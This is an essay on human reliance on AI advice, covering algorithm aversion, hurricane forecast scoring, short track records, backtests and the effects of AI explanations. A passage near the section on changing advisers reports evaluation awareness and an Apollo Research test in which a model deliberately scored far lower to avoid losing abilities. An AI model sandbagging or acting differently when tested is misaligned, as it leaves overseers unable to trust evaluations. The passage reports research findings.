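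All of these remedies for under-reliance increase the use of an algorithm without making it more accurate, so they suit an algorithm that deserves more use. Telling people that thousands of others found a tool useful would presumably also lead them to over-rely on a bad one. The 2018 participants gained from their new willingness to use the model because it performed better than they did.

Practice with feedback is more promising here because it gives people evidence of how good the advice is. *The Confidence Equation*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues, summarises six experiments on corporate credit ratings published in the *Journal of Management Studies*. Participants made an estimate, saw an AI's advice, and could then revise. They worked through 30 rounds and learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Across three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied on its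 advice more, and their accuracy rose. They never deferred completely, and most final answers lay between their first estimate and the AI's. The pull towards their own first estimate was slightly stronger when the adviser was human.

Feedback increased reliance here but reduced it in 2015, possibly because the credit raters could take as much or as little of each piece of advice as they liked and had many chances to see how ignoring it hurt their results. Dietvorst's participants made one binding choice after 10 or 15 examples. Initial expectations may matter as well, because moderate errors that disappoint someone who expected near perfection will reassure someone who expected little. None of these experiments varied both expectations and the freedom to adjust, so this explanation remains a guess.

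### Distrust of machines or distrust of novelty

When a committee turns down an AI's unusual finding, it may be objecting to the AI or to the unusualness. People penalise unusual ideas from other people too. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to expert evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The experts gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. People had written all the proposals, so aversion to algorithms played no part in the scores.

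The lower scores could be justified if novel projects fail more often. By the threshold rule, though, a large enough payoff would make up for the extra failures. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the experts marked the novel proposals down too far.

An experimenter could tell the two kinds of distrust apart by randomly attributing half of a set of ordinary findings and half of a set of unusual ones to an AI, and the rest to a scientist. Suppose reviewers marked unusual findings down by one point when they were attributed to a scientist and by three when they were attributed to an AI. The extra two points would be a penalty on novelty from machines in particular. It is not clear whether anyone has run this experiment. Logg and colleagues varied the label on the advice but not how unusual it was, and Boudreau and colleagues studied novelty without machines.

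Several experiments address a related question, how the distance between the advice and a person's own view affects their response, but their results disagree. In Logg's photograph experiment, the weight people gave the advice was unrelated to how far from it they had started. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio and then received an AI's recommendation. Those who started far from the recommendation stayed far from it. For every 10 points of additional distance at the start, 9.25 remained at the end, and the margin of error includes 10. Some of this may be reasonable, because the choice of portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants to take, and the saver may know that better than the AI.

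*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans estimated how likely it was that somebody was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's verdict of "over" or "under". (DGP stands for data-generating process, here whatever lies behind the AI's recommendation.) The participants gave more than 60,000 pairs of estimates. On average they moved towards the verdict, and they moved furthest when they had been nearly certain of the opposite.

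Someone who applied Bayes's theorem with a fixed view of the AI's reliability would do the reverse. Suppose the AI is four times as likely to answer "over" for a person who is over 21 as for one who isn't. That answer should raise an estimate of 50% to 80%, but an estimate of 5% only to about 17%. Perhaps a flat contradiction makes people doubt their first impression. The limits of the scale may also be partly responsible, since someone who carelessly enters 2% has little room to revise except upward. Surprise seems at least to attract attention. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that many participants did not read the AI's explanations closely, and that how much attention they paid depended on how surprising the explanation was.

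Contradicting a person's guess about someone's age is a much smaller step than claiming a pattern that no expert suspected. Everyone has some idea of what a 21-year-old looks like, but ophthalmologists had no initial guess about whether a retina was a man's or a woman's, so the advice had nothing to shift.

In some of the credit-rating experiments, Lee and colleagues also showed participants the company's rating from the previous year. Participants were much more likely to follow the AI when its recommendation was close to that rating, and they went back to their own intuition when the two conflicted. A finding without precedent has no earlier figure to support it, so if these experiments are any guide, it will lose some influence for that reason alone.

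People's beliefs about what machines are good at may also count against machine advice. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants compared the model with a human forecaster on particular skills. They credited the model with consistency and with avoiding obvious mistakes, but thought the human was better at finding underappreciated candidates, with average scores of 3.7 and 4.0 on a scale where 5 meant that the human was much better. Developers of discovery systems say their machines have this skill of spotting what everybody else has overlooked.

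Experts usually make the decisions about such findings, and expertise does not seem to make people more receptive. Logg and colleagues asked 301 laypeople and 70 professionals who worked on American national security to forecast matters such as Brexit and Tesla's sales. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the laypeople did better with the algorithm's advice because the professionals largely ignored it. The laypeople did better even though one of the algorithm's forecasts was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and the government imposed them days before the deadline.

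In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military training made no detectable difference to how often people rejected correct AI advice. Members of the American public rejected it 45.1% of the time, and a sample from the military academy at West Point rejected it 44.4% of the time. The paper counts these rejections as algorithm aversion, but "under-reliance" is more precise, since a person may reject correct advice out of confidence in their own answer without preferring humans to machines.

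## What a track record can show, and where it stops

People who can see how an AI's earlier recommendations turned out can judge it by those results instead of relying on their general opinion of machines. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center were in this position in 2025, when they began using a Google DeepMind model whose workings they could not follow. Each season gives them hundreds of forecasts to score, so a track record builds up quickly.

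### How the hurricane forecasters came to use the model

According to *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025), Google's earlier AI weather models predicted the paths of storms fairly well but their strength poorly, and forecasters did not fully trust them. The developers trained a new model on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. It makes predictions from patterns in that data, whereas physics-based models solve equations for the movement of air and heat. For each storm, it produces 50 possible futures. Two of the developers showed it to the center's specialists in Miami in March 2025.

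Before the season got going, the evidence came from past storms. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) describes tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which the model's five-day forecasts placed storms on average 140 km closer to their actual positions than the leading physics-based ensemble did. Kate Musgrave's team at Colorado State University also evaluated the model and found it at least as good as the best models in use, but Musgrave wanted real-time forecasts to confirm the result. NOAA, the center's parent agency, signed a research agreement under which Google supplied forecasts in near real time and government scientists scored them.

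The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes the 2025 season as one of experimentation at the National Hurricane Center. The center tested AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions, and forecasters used them as guidance while gaining experience with them. They also kept the physics-based models, partly because the two kinds of model make different errors.

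Hurricane Melissa came late in that season. In its first days, some models predicted that it would stay weak and move to Haiti, while others predicted that it would strengthen and move towards Jamaica. Five days before landfall, the DeepMind model gave an 80% probability that Melissa would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the top of the scale, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026). The National Hurricane Center then forecast, for the first time, that a storm with Category 1 winds would reach Category 5. The official track forecast four days ahead was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 km), according to slides from NOAA. Melissa reached Category 5 on 27 October, as the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24* (2025) records, and hit Jamaica the next day, killing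 dozens of people.

WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the model gave forecasters the extra confidence to issue such aggressive forecasts. The forecasters also had high-resolution physics-based models and aircraft measurements, so we can't know what they would have forecast without it. Hogsett praised the AI models' performance on Melissa but warned against judging any tool by one storm, noting that the traditional models had done better on others. A DeepMind representative gave the same warning, according to KION.

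### Scoring the forecasts

The center measures a track error as the distance between the forecast position of the storm's centre and its actual position. Average errors depend on how difficult the year's storms were, so it also calculates skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline for track forecasts is a simple statistical program that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no data on the current atmosphere. A skill of 0 means the forecast did as well as this program, 100 means the forecast was perfect, and a negative number means the program did better.

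The correction can reverse a conclusion. The official 48-hour forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms showed slightly more skill in 2025 than over the previous five years (40.7%, up from 39.4%), although their average error rose from 10.0 to 13.7 knots. The storms were much harder to predict, so the baseline's error rose more, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots.

Models also have to be compared on the same forecasts. The DeepMind model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025. The official 48-hour forecasts had an average track error of 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 that the center could score, but 49.2 over the 135 for which every compared model was available. The DeepMind model's average error on those 135 was 41.4, or 7.8 miles less than the official error. Comparing 41.4 with 53.4 would have overstated the difference as 12 miles.

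These figures come from the center's review of the season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, March 2026). The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts that season, each covering several lead times. The skill percentages in the table are calculated from the errors.

| Hours ahead | Shared forecasts | Official error (nautical miles) | DeepMind error | Baseline error | Official skill | DeepMind skill |
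|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 41.0 | 50% | 52% |
| 24 | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 88.8 | 65% | 70% |
| 48 | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 191.0 | 74% | 78% |
| 72 | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 293.5 | 72% | 77% |
| 96 | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 377.2 | 70% | 70% |
| 120 | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 428.8 | 61% | 60% |

The model was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours and about as accurate after that. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate from 48 hours onwards, with a five-day error of 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecasts. Neither was clearly better at forecasting wind speed in the Atlantic.

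Hogsett's Q&A, however, says the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The center's own numbers for tracks in 2025 don't support this. The claim is easier to defend over longer periods, because from 2023 to 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts were about as skilful as the best combinations of models, but the DeepMind model was too new to be included in that comparison.

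The official forecasters could usually see the model's output, so their forecast isn't a separate competitor either. Departing from the model made their Atlantic track forecasts a little worse on average, up to three days ahead. In hindsight that looks like mild under-reliance, but it's understandable because they had only tests on old storms to go by when the season began.

The DeepMind model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, calculated that its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September were as much as 30% better than the official ones (WPLG Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones. In October, the model predicted the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall to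 within a few hours three days ahead, while traditional models expected the storm to land farther west and at least a day later than it did (Lowry, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, 2026). The center's director said the model did worse than the official forecast on Isaias's strength (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Franklin's preliminary figures in mid-October still showed the model ahead on track forecasts.

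A lower average error doesn't make a forecast better for every purpose. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts swung back and forth from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Officials who have to order an evacuation may reasonably accept a slightly larger error to get a forecast that doesn't change every six hours, but the skill formula doesn't measure that stability.

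### How much a short record can establish

Suppose an adviser has been right n times in a row. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a run is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a failure rate as still possible unless it would give the run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

f ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − f is about −f when f is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 30 successes and no failures, the failure rate may still be about 10%. A hospital that can tolerate one serious failure in a thousand would need about 3,000 clean cases, and more if a few of them went wrong.

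Discovery systems seldom have records free of failures, but a short record leaves just as much doubt as a flawed one. The research director's AI had 30 successes in 200 picks, and the usual 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 21%. The pilot plan makes money anywhere in that range. If the director had seen only 20 picks, three of them successful, the estimate would still be 15%, but the interval would run from about 5% to 36%. At 5% the AI would be no better than a random draw, while at 36% the director could fund every pick without a pilot.

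The rule also applies to runs of failures. If the true success rate is 15%, a run of 18 failures still has slightly more than a 5% chance, so ruling out that rate by the same standard takes 19.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent, but hurricane forecasts are not. The center issues a new one every six hours, and if a model misjudges the winds steering a storm, several forecasts in a row will miss in the same direction. The 135 shared forecasts at 48 hours came from at most 11 named storms. If the model and the official forecasters were equally good, the model would still have about an 11% chance of winning on eight or more of 11 storms. The lead appeared in both oceans in 2025 and again in 2026, which is better evidence than any number of extra forecasts for the same storms. But the second season added little evidence from the Atlantic, where NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up*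 (2026) lists ten named storms and only one hurricane. Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific.

A single success is the weakest track record. The 80% forecast for Melissa came true, but it would have come true half the time even if the correct probability had been 50%.

### Whether the new case resembles the old ones

Any new prediction can be grouped with earlier ones in many ways, and the adviser's success rate may differ from group to group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference-class problem, and it is why Goldman's test of past record is hard to apply to a new question.

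The groups can differ more than an outsider would guess. In the Atlantic in 2025, the main European physics-based model had a skill of 66% at predicting a storm's position 48 hours ahead. Its skill at predicting the same storms' wind speeds over that period was about −6%, which is worse than the baseline. The newer European AI model had the same weakness. WPLG Local 10 describes the AI model's track forecasts as promising and its strength forecasts as "absolutely atrocious". A forecaster who had followed only the track forecasts would have had no reason to expect such poor forecasts of strength.

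For Melissa, forecasters could judge the model's prediction against all its forecasts that season, many of which were good. They could also judge it against forecasts of sudden strengthening, which were fewer, or against forecasts that a Category 1 storm would reach Category 5, which the center had never issued. A narrower group contains more relevant cases but fewer of them. Relying on the broad record was reasonable here because the model was making its usual kind of forecast, though for an unusual storm, and the forecasters had other evidence to compare with its prediction.

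A track record is weaker evidence when an AI proposes something without precedent. Suppose 180 of the research director's 200 results were for familiar types of compound, and 30 of those succeeded, while the other 20 were for types nobody had made before, and all of them failed. The overall success rate is still 15%. At 95% confidence, the success rate for unfamiliar types could be anywhere from zero to about 14%, so the AI may be nearly as good at them as at familiar ones, or no use at all. If the next recommendation is for an unfamiliar type, the 180 results for familiar types are little help in judging it.

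A developer, or anyone else who chooses which cases to report, can make a system look better by including only the diseases, markets or months in which it did best, even if every figure is correct. The hurricane center limits this by fixing its rules beforehand. It includes a model in the main comparison only if the model was available for at least two-thirds of the forecasts at every lead time, and it scores all included models on the same cases.

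### Advice that nobody follows up

A forecasting center can score a hurricane model's forecasts even when forecasters ignored them, because the storm's path is observed either way. But a laboratory that declines to make a compound an AI suggested never finds out whether it would have worked, so its record of the AI contains mostly the suggestions that people were already inclined to accept.

Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan built a mathematical model of this situation in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023). A doctor sees a series of patients and decides whether to biopsy each one. The machine recommends for or against, and the doctor also makes a judgment. When the two disagree, the doctor follows whichever seems more likely to be right, given the machine's record so far. Because the stakes are high, the doctor does what seems best for each patient and never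 orders a biopsy merely to test the machine. A biopsy reveals whether the machine was right, and the doctor's opinion of the machine rises or falls accordingly. Without a biopsy, that opinion stays the same.

De Véricourt and Gurkan showed that even after many patients, a doctor may not learn whether a machine is the better decision-maker. Under some conditions, the doctor keeps overruling the machine regularly and never decides which of them is better. Under others, the doctor may become convinced that the machine is better when it is worse.

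A simplified version with the research director shows how a good adviser can be dropped too early. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be good, with 40% of its picks succeeding, or worthless, with 5% succeeding. Each project costs 10 and pays 50 if it succeeds, so the director funds a pick only if its estimated chance of success is above 20%. The estimate for the first pick is 22.5%, so the director funds it. If it fails, Bayes's theorem lowers the probability that the AI is good from 50% to 39%, and the estimate for the next pick to 18.5%. The director then stops funding the AI's picks and sees no more results. A good AI has a 60% chance of being dropped after its first pick, even though its picks would have earned an average of 10 each.

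The director applied the threshold correctly each time but mistakenly ignored what could be learned from each project. Funding a second project would lose 0.73 on average, but it would have an 18.5% chance of succeeding, and the director would then expect to gain 7.1 on a third. That prospect is worth about 1.3, so the second project would be worth funding even if only one more were to follow.

The opposite error arises when people follow a machine's advice to do nothing. If a doctor skips a biopsy on the machine's advice, a missed tumour doesn't count against the machine until the patient falls ill. In the research director's pool, the AI passed over 20 of the 50 good projects. The director can't discover this from the 200 picks, because their 15% success rate would be the same whether the AI had missed 20 good projects or 200.

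Finding good projects among the rejected ones takes a lot of testing, because only 20 of those 800 were good. A random sample of 80 would contain about two. Still, testing a few rejected projects chosen at random is the most direct way to find out what the machine misses, and testing a few of its picks that people turned down shows what the people miss.

### Past data and real use

A developer with no track record yet can run a new system on old data and count how often it would have been right. This test, which traders call a backtest, is quick and cheap, but it tends to overstate the system's accuracy because someone usually chose the system after seeing how well it did on that data.

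Traders measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe interest rate divided by how much the returns vary. Measured over one year, a worthless strategy's ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a trader tries 100 unrelated worthless strategies, the best will on average show a ratio of about 2.5, which would be outstanding if it were real. An investor who sees only the best result can't tell that the trader tried 99 other strategies.

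In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online trading platform. They compared each strategy's backtest with its performance on at least six months of prices recorded after its author had finished it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. The more often an author had backtested a strategy, the more its performance fell afterwards.

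Even a real pattern may fade once people act on it, if their actions can affect what is being predicted. This can happen with share returns but not with the path of a hurricane. McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns. The returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower after the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as the most that chance patterns in the original data could explain, and attribute the further fall to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

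The best-known case in medicine concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals, built a model that warns staff which patients may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model independently in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 67% of those. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly, or 7% of sepsis cases, and this is the most important result for a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

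Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, the company changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. A 2024 Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues may explain why the original figures were so high. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The model had probably been responding in part to signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they ordered. Predictions based on such signs can score well in a backtest without telling doctors anything new.

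The hurricane model did well in its first live season, but its backtest may also have overstated its accuracy. On the storms of 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts were on average 140 km more accurate than the European ensemble's. In 2025, its five-day advantage over the European centre's single physics-based forecast was less than 3 km in the Atlantic and about 90 km in the eastern Pacific. The comparison is rough, because a single forecast differs from an ensemble and the live samples contained only 59 and 49 forecasts. Still, Musgrave's wish to wait for real-time results was sensible. The same caution now applies to the European centre's AI model. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut its errors in storm strength on the 2025 storms to a third of their previous size. WPLG Local 10 advised readers to stay wary for the rest of the season because the correction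 did not yet cover the ensembles that forecasters mostly use.

### When the adviser changes

A track record belongs to a particular version of a system. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced a new version on 3 September, in the middle of the hurricane season. Meszaros reports that developers update physics-based models once a year at best, while AI models can change within weeks. A season's average may therefore mix the results of several versions. For Isaias, though, all the current DeepMind versions performed almost equally well, according to an analysis Lowry cites from HurriLab, the company Hogsett founded after leaving the center.

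An update can make a model worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what random guessing would achieve. Users who had checked the March version had no grounds for confidence in the June version, though both were called GPT-4.

Developers can backtest a new version on old cases, but it may have learned from those cases. Running the old and new versions side by side on fresh cases is better, and the hurricane center can do that within a season. A drug company may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was right. By then its supplier may have replaced the system several times, so even a good record would apply to a version no longer in use.

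A system may also perform differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The results were accurate for test conditions, but American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn a similar ability in training. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

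Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and there is some evidence that this happens. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents stating that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped from 99% accuracy to 34%. The researchers designed the situation to encourage this behaviour, so the result shows that it is possible but not how common it is. Still, it gives a buyer reason to prefer results from ordinary use, where the system cannot tell which cases someone will score. The hurricane model's record is of this kind, because the model receives the same weather observations whether or not anyone is scoring it.

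## What explanations do to people's reliance

Buyers often ask for a reason when they can't judge an AI by its track record, because the record is short or belongs to an older version. A large language model can write a narrative explanation within seconds, but this rationale may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. Regulators generally expect reasons to help people catch bad advice. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output.

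An explanation can make people follow more of the advice, right or wrong, or it can help them tell right advice from wrong, which psychologists call discrimination. Either effect could raise overall accuracy. Ben, the laboratory manager who followed 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, made 58 good decisions out of 100. If explanations led him to follow 80% of both, he would make 62, but only because his AI is right 70 times in 100. He would be no better at spotting its mistakes. With an AI that is right 30 times in 100, the same change would cut his good decisions from 42 to 38. If explanations instead led him to follow 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong, he would make 68 good decisions with the first AI and 52 with the second.

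### Screening 48 health innovations

MIT Solve runs yearly contests for ventures with a social purpose, and it has to reject many entries before anyone studies the best ones closely. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment on this first stage. Seventy-two experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 community screeners judged 48 real entries to its 2024 contest on health equity. They used a fixed list of criteria, some factual and some subjective, to decide whether each entry should advance.

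The researchers had GPT-4 recommend passing or failing each entry. They compared three conditions: no AI, a recommendation without an explanation, and the same recommendation with a narrative explanation. Each screener worked in two of the three, chosen at random. GPT-4 generated both the recommendations and the narratives from patterns in its training text, so the narratives did not show the model's inner workings.

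The researchers have reported the results differently in successive versions of the paper. In the early version, screeners with either kind of AI advice failed entries 9 percentage points more often than screeners without it. Narratives made no significant difference when GPT-4 failed an entry on factual criteria, but on matters of opinion, screeners followed the advice 12 points more often when it came with a narrative. The narratives therefore had more influence on the judgments that were harder to check. One hopeful result in that version was that screeners who clicked through the advice more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it failed an entry on factual grounds, especially if they had a narrative to read.

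The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI advice made better decisions than people working alone. Narratives made people follow the advice more often but did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest version, black-box advice improved decisions but advice with narratives did not. Screeners with narratives were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more entries that deserved to advance. The researchers think people were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

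According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version by the technology company Okoone, screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% without its advice. If that is right, the narratives barely changed how often people agreed with GPT-4 and mostly affected which recommendations they accepted, so anyone monitoring only the rate of agreement would have seen almost no difference between the two designs.

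Wrongful rejections can cost more than wrongful approvals. In the research director's example, turning down a good project forgoes a profit of 40, while funding a bad one loses 10. A narrative that leads the director to reject three more bad projects but also one more good one therefore lowers total profit. In fraud detection or quality control, wrongful approvals may well cost more, and the researchers suggest that narratives could be useful there.

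The researchers counted a screener's decision as correct if it matched the judgment of four experts, but nobody yet knows which of the innovations will succeed. Experts also tend to mark down highly novel proposals, as the grant competition run by Boudreau and colleagues showed, so some entries that the screeners "wrongly" advanced may have been better than the panel thought. The evidence is also more limited than the total of 3,002 decisions suggests, because those decisions cover only 48 entries, with about 63 decisions each. The finding about wrongful rejections depends on the few entries that GPT-4 failed and the panel would have passed.

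### Gains when the AI is right, losses when it is wrong

In medical experiments, researchers usually know the right answer, so they can measure the effect of an explanation separately for good and bad advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to judge whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from a neural network. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was always right about ten and wrong about two.

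One group saw only the network's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the network, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph by a language model giving reasons for the prediction. Without an explanation, people's accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the network was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With the language model's reasons, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1.

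Because there were only two possible answers, these changes show directly how often people followed the network. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons made people 4.8 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 6.5 points more likely to accept wrong advice, so the reasons did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

Whether that helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by g points when the AI is right and lowers it by l points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the net effect is

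a × g − (1 − a) × l,

and the explanation does more good than harm only if a is above l/(g + l). For the written reasons, that threshold is 6.5/11.3, or 58%. Xu's network was right 83% of the time, so written reasons came out ahead by about 2.9 points, although the overall differences between the formats could have been due to chance. The extra damage from wrong advice was statistically significant.

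Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found much the same in 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. The students read 15 short cases each and spread 100 percentage points over five possible medicines, before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. The advice was right 73% of the time, while the students had averaged 62% on a preliminary test. Adding reasons to the advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when the advice was wrong.

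The table compares each kind of explanation with the same advice without one. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Who received the advice | Explanation added | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Net effect in the experiment | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Heat map | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.6 | 44% |
| Laypeople | Similar photographs | +2.3 | −2.4 | +1.5 | 51% |
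| Laypeople | Written reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 | 58% |
| Medical students | Written reasons | +6.3 | −4.9 | +3.3 | 44% |

All four net effects are positive because both AI systems were right far more often than they were wrong. Discovery systems, however, are often wrong about most of their picks. If only 15% of an AI's picks were good and a director responded to written reasons as Xu's laypeople did, the reasons would on average add 0.29 per pick from good projects the director would otherwise have missed and lose 0.55 per pick on bad ones, reducing profit by about 0.26 per pick. The director might learn to treat such an AI with more suspicion, so this estimate is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

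The medical students' ability to tell right advice from wrong may even have got worse. Reasons made them revise their beliefs more, and this increase was nearly three times as large for wrong advice as for right advice. They updated as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, both above the true 73%. Presenting the advice as probabilities did not protect them, since reasons then did more harm when the AI was wrong.

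These effects also occur when the text is shorter or less polished. Other experimenters varied how persuasive a language model's narratives were. With the narratives, people were about as accurate as with the prediction alone, but they relied more on both right and wrong predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect with older forms of explanation, which made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

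### Does expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues also gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in a photograph from hundreds of possibilities. The prediction without an explanation helped most, raising the share of correct first diagnoses by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 18 for written reasons. This difference too may be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

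The researchers call the physicians resilient, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so an effect as large as the one on laypeople was impossible. Each physician saw two or three cases with wrong advice, which makes fewer than 100 such decisions for each kind of explanation. Without any AI, they would have been right in perhaps 11 of those.

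Better evidence comes from 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. Orson Xu, quoted by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests that clinicians check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use it to form an opinion. Consistent with this, when the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points among those with written reasons.

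Two other findings make expertise look less dependable. In the MIT Solve experiment, narratives affected experts and non-experts alike. Among Khanna's students, wrong advice did the most harm to those who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves, presumably because a capable person who is willing to reconsider is easier to talk out of a right answer. Reasons raised these students' accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 when the AI was wrong, for a net loss of about 0.7 points. The less competent but very confident students gained 9.9 points when the AI was right and lost only about 2.5 when it was wrong.

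If Xu's interpretation is correct, expertise will help least with findings that have no precedent. A dermatologist can compare the AI's diagnosis of a mole with their own, but an ophthalmologist reading a fluent explanation of why a retina belonged to a man would, like a layperson, have had no judgment of their own to compare it with.

### How much a convincing reason is worth

A narrative is evidence that a recommendation is right only if the AI is less likely to produce an equally convincing one for a recommendation that is wrong. By Bayes's theorem,

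new odds = old odds × (chance of so convincing a narrative if the pick is good / chance if it is bad).

If the AI writes equally well about good and bad picks, the fraction is 1, and a pick with a 15% chance of being good still has a 15% chance after the director reads the narrative. But a small difference would matter. If 90% of good picks and 60% of bad ones came with a convincing narrative, a convincing one would raise the chance to about 21%, just above the director's threshold for funding a project without a pilot. Passing the pilot test, which 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones do, multiplies the odds by eight, compared with one and a half for the convincing narrative.

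Khanna and colleagues argue that for current language models the fraction is close to 1, because a model bases its reasons on what it has observed about a case, and those observations are the same whether its conclusion is right or wrong. People respond to good explanations partly from experience with other people, who often hesitate or hedge when their reasons are weak. Xu and colleagues saw how an explanation can mislead people even when it is accurate. Their language model rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. When the network labelled a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, the language model wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, which was true and is also one of the standard warning signs of melanoma.

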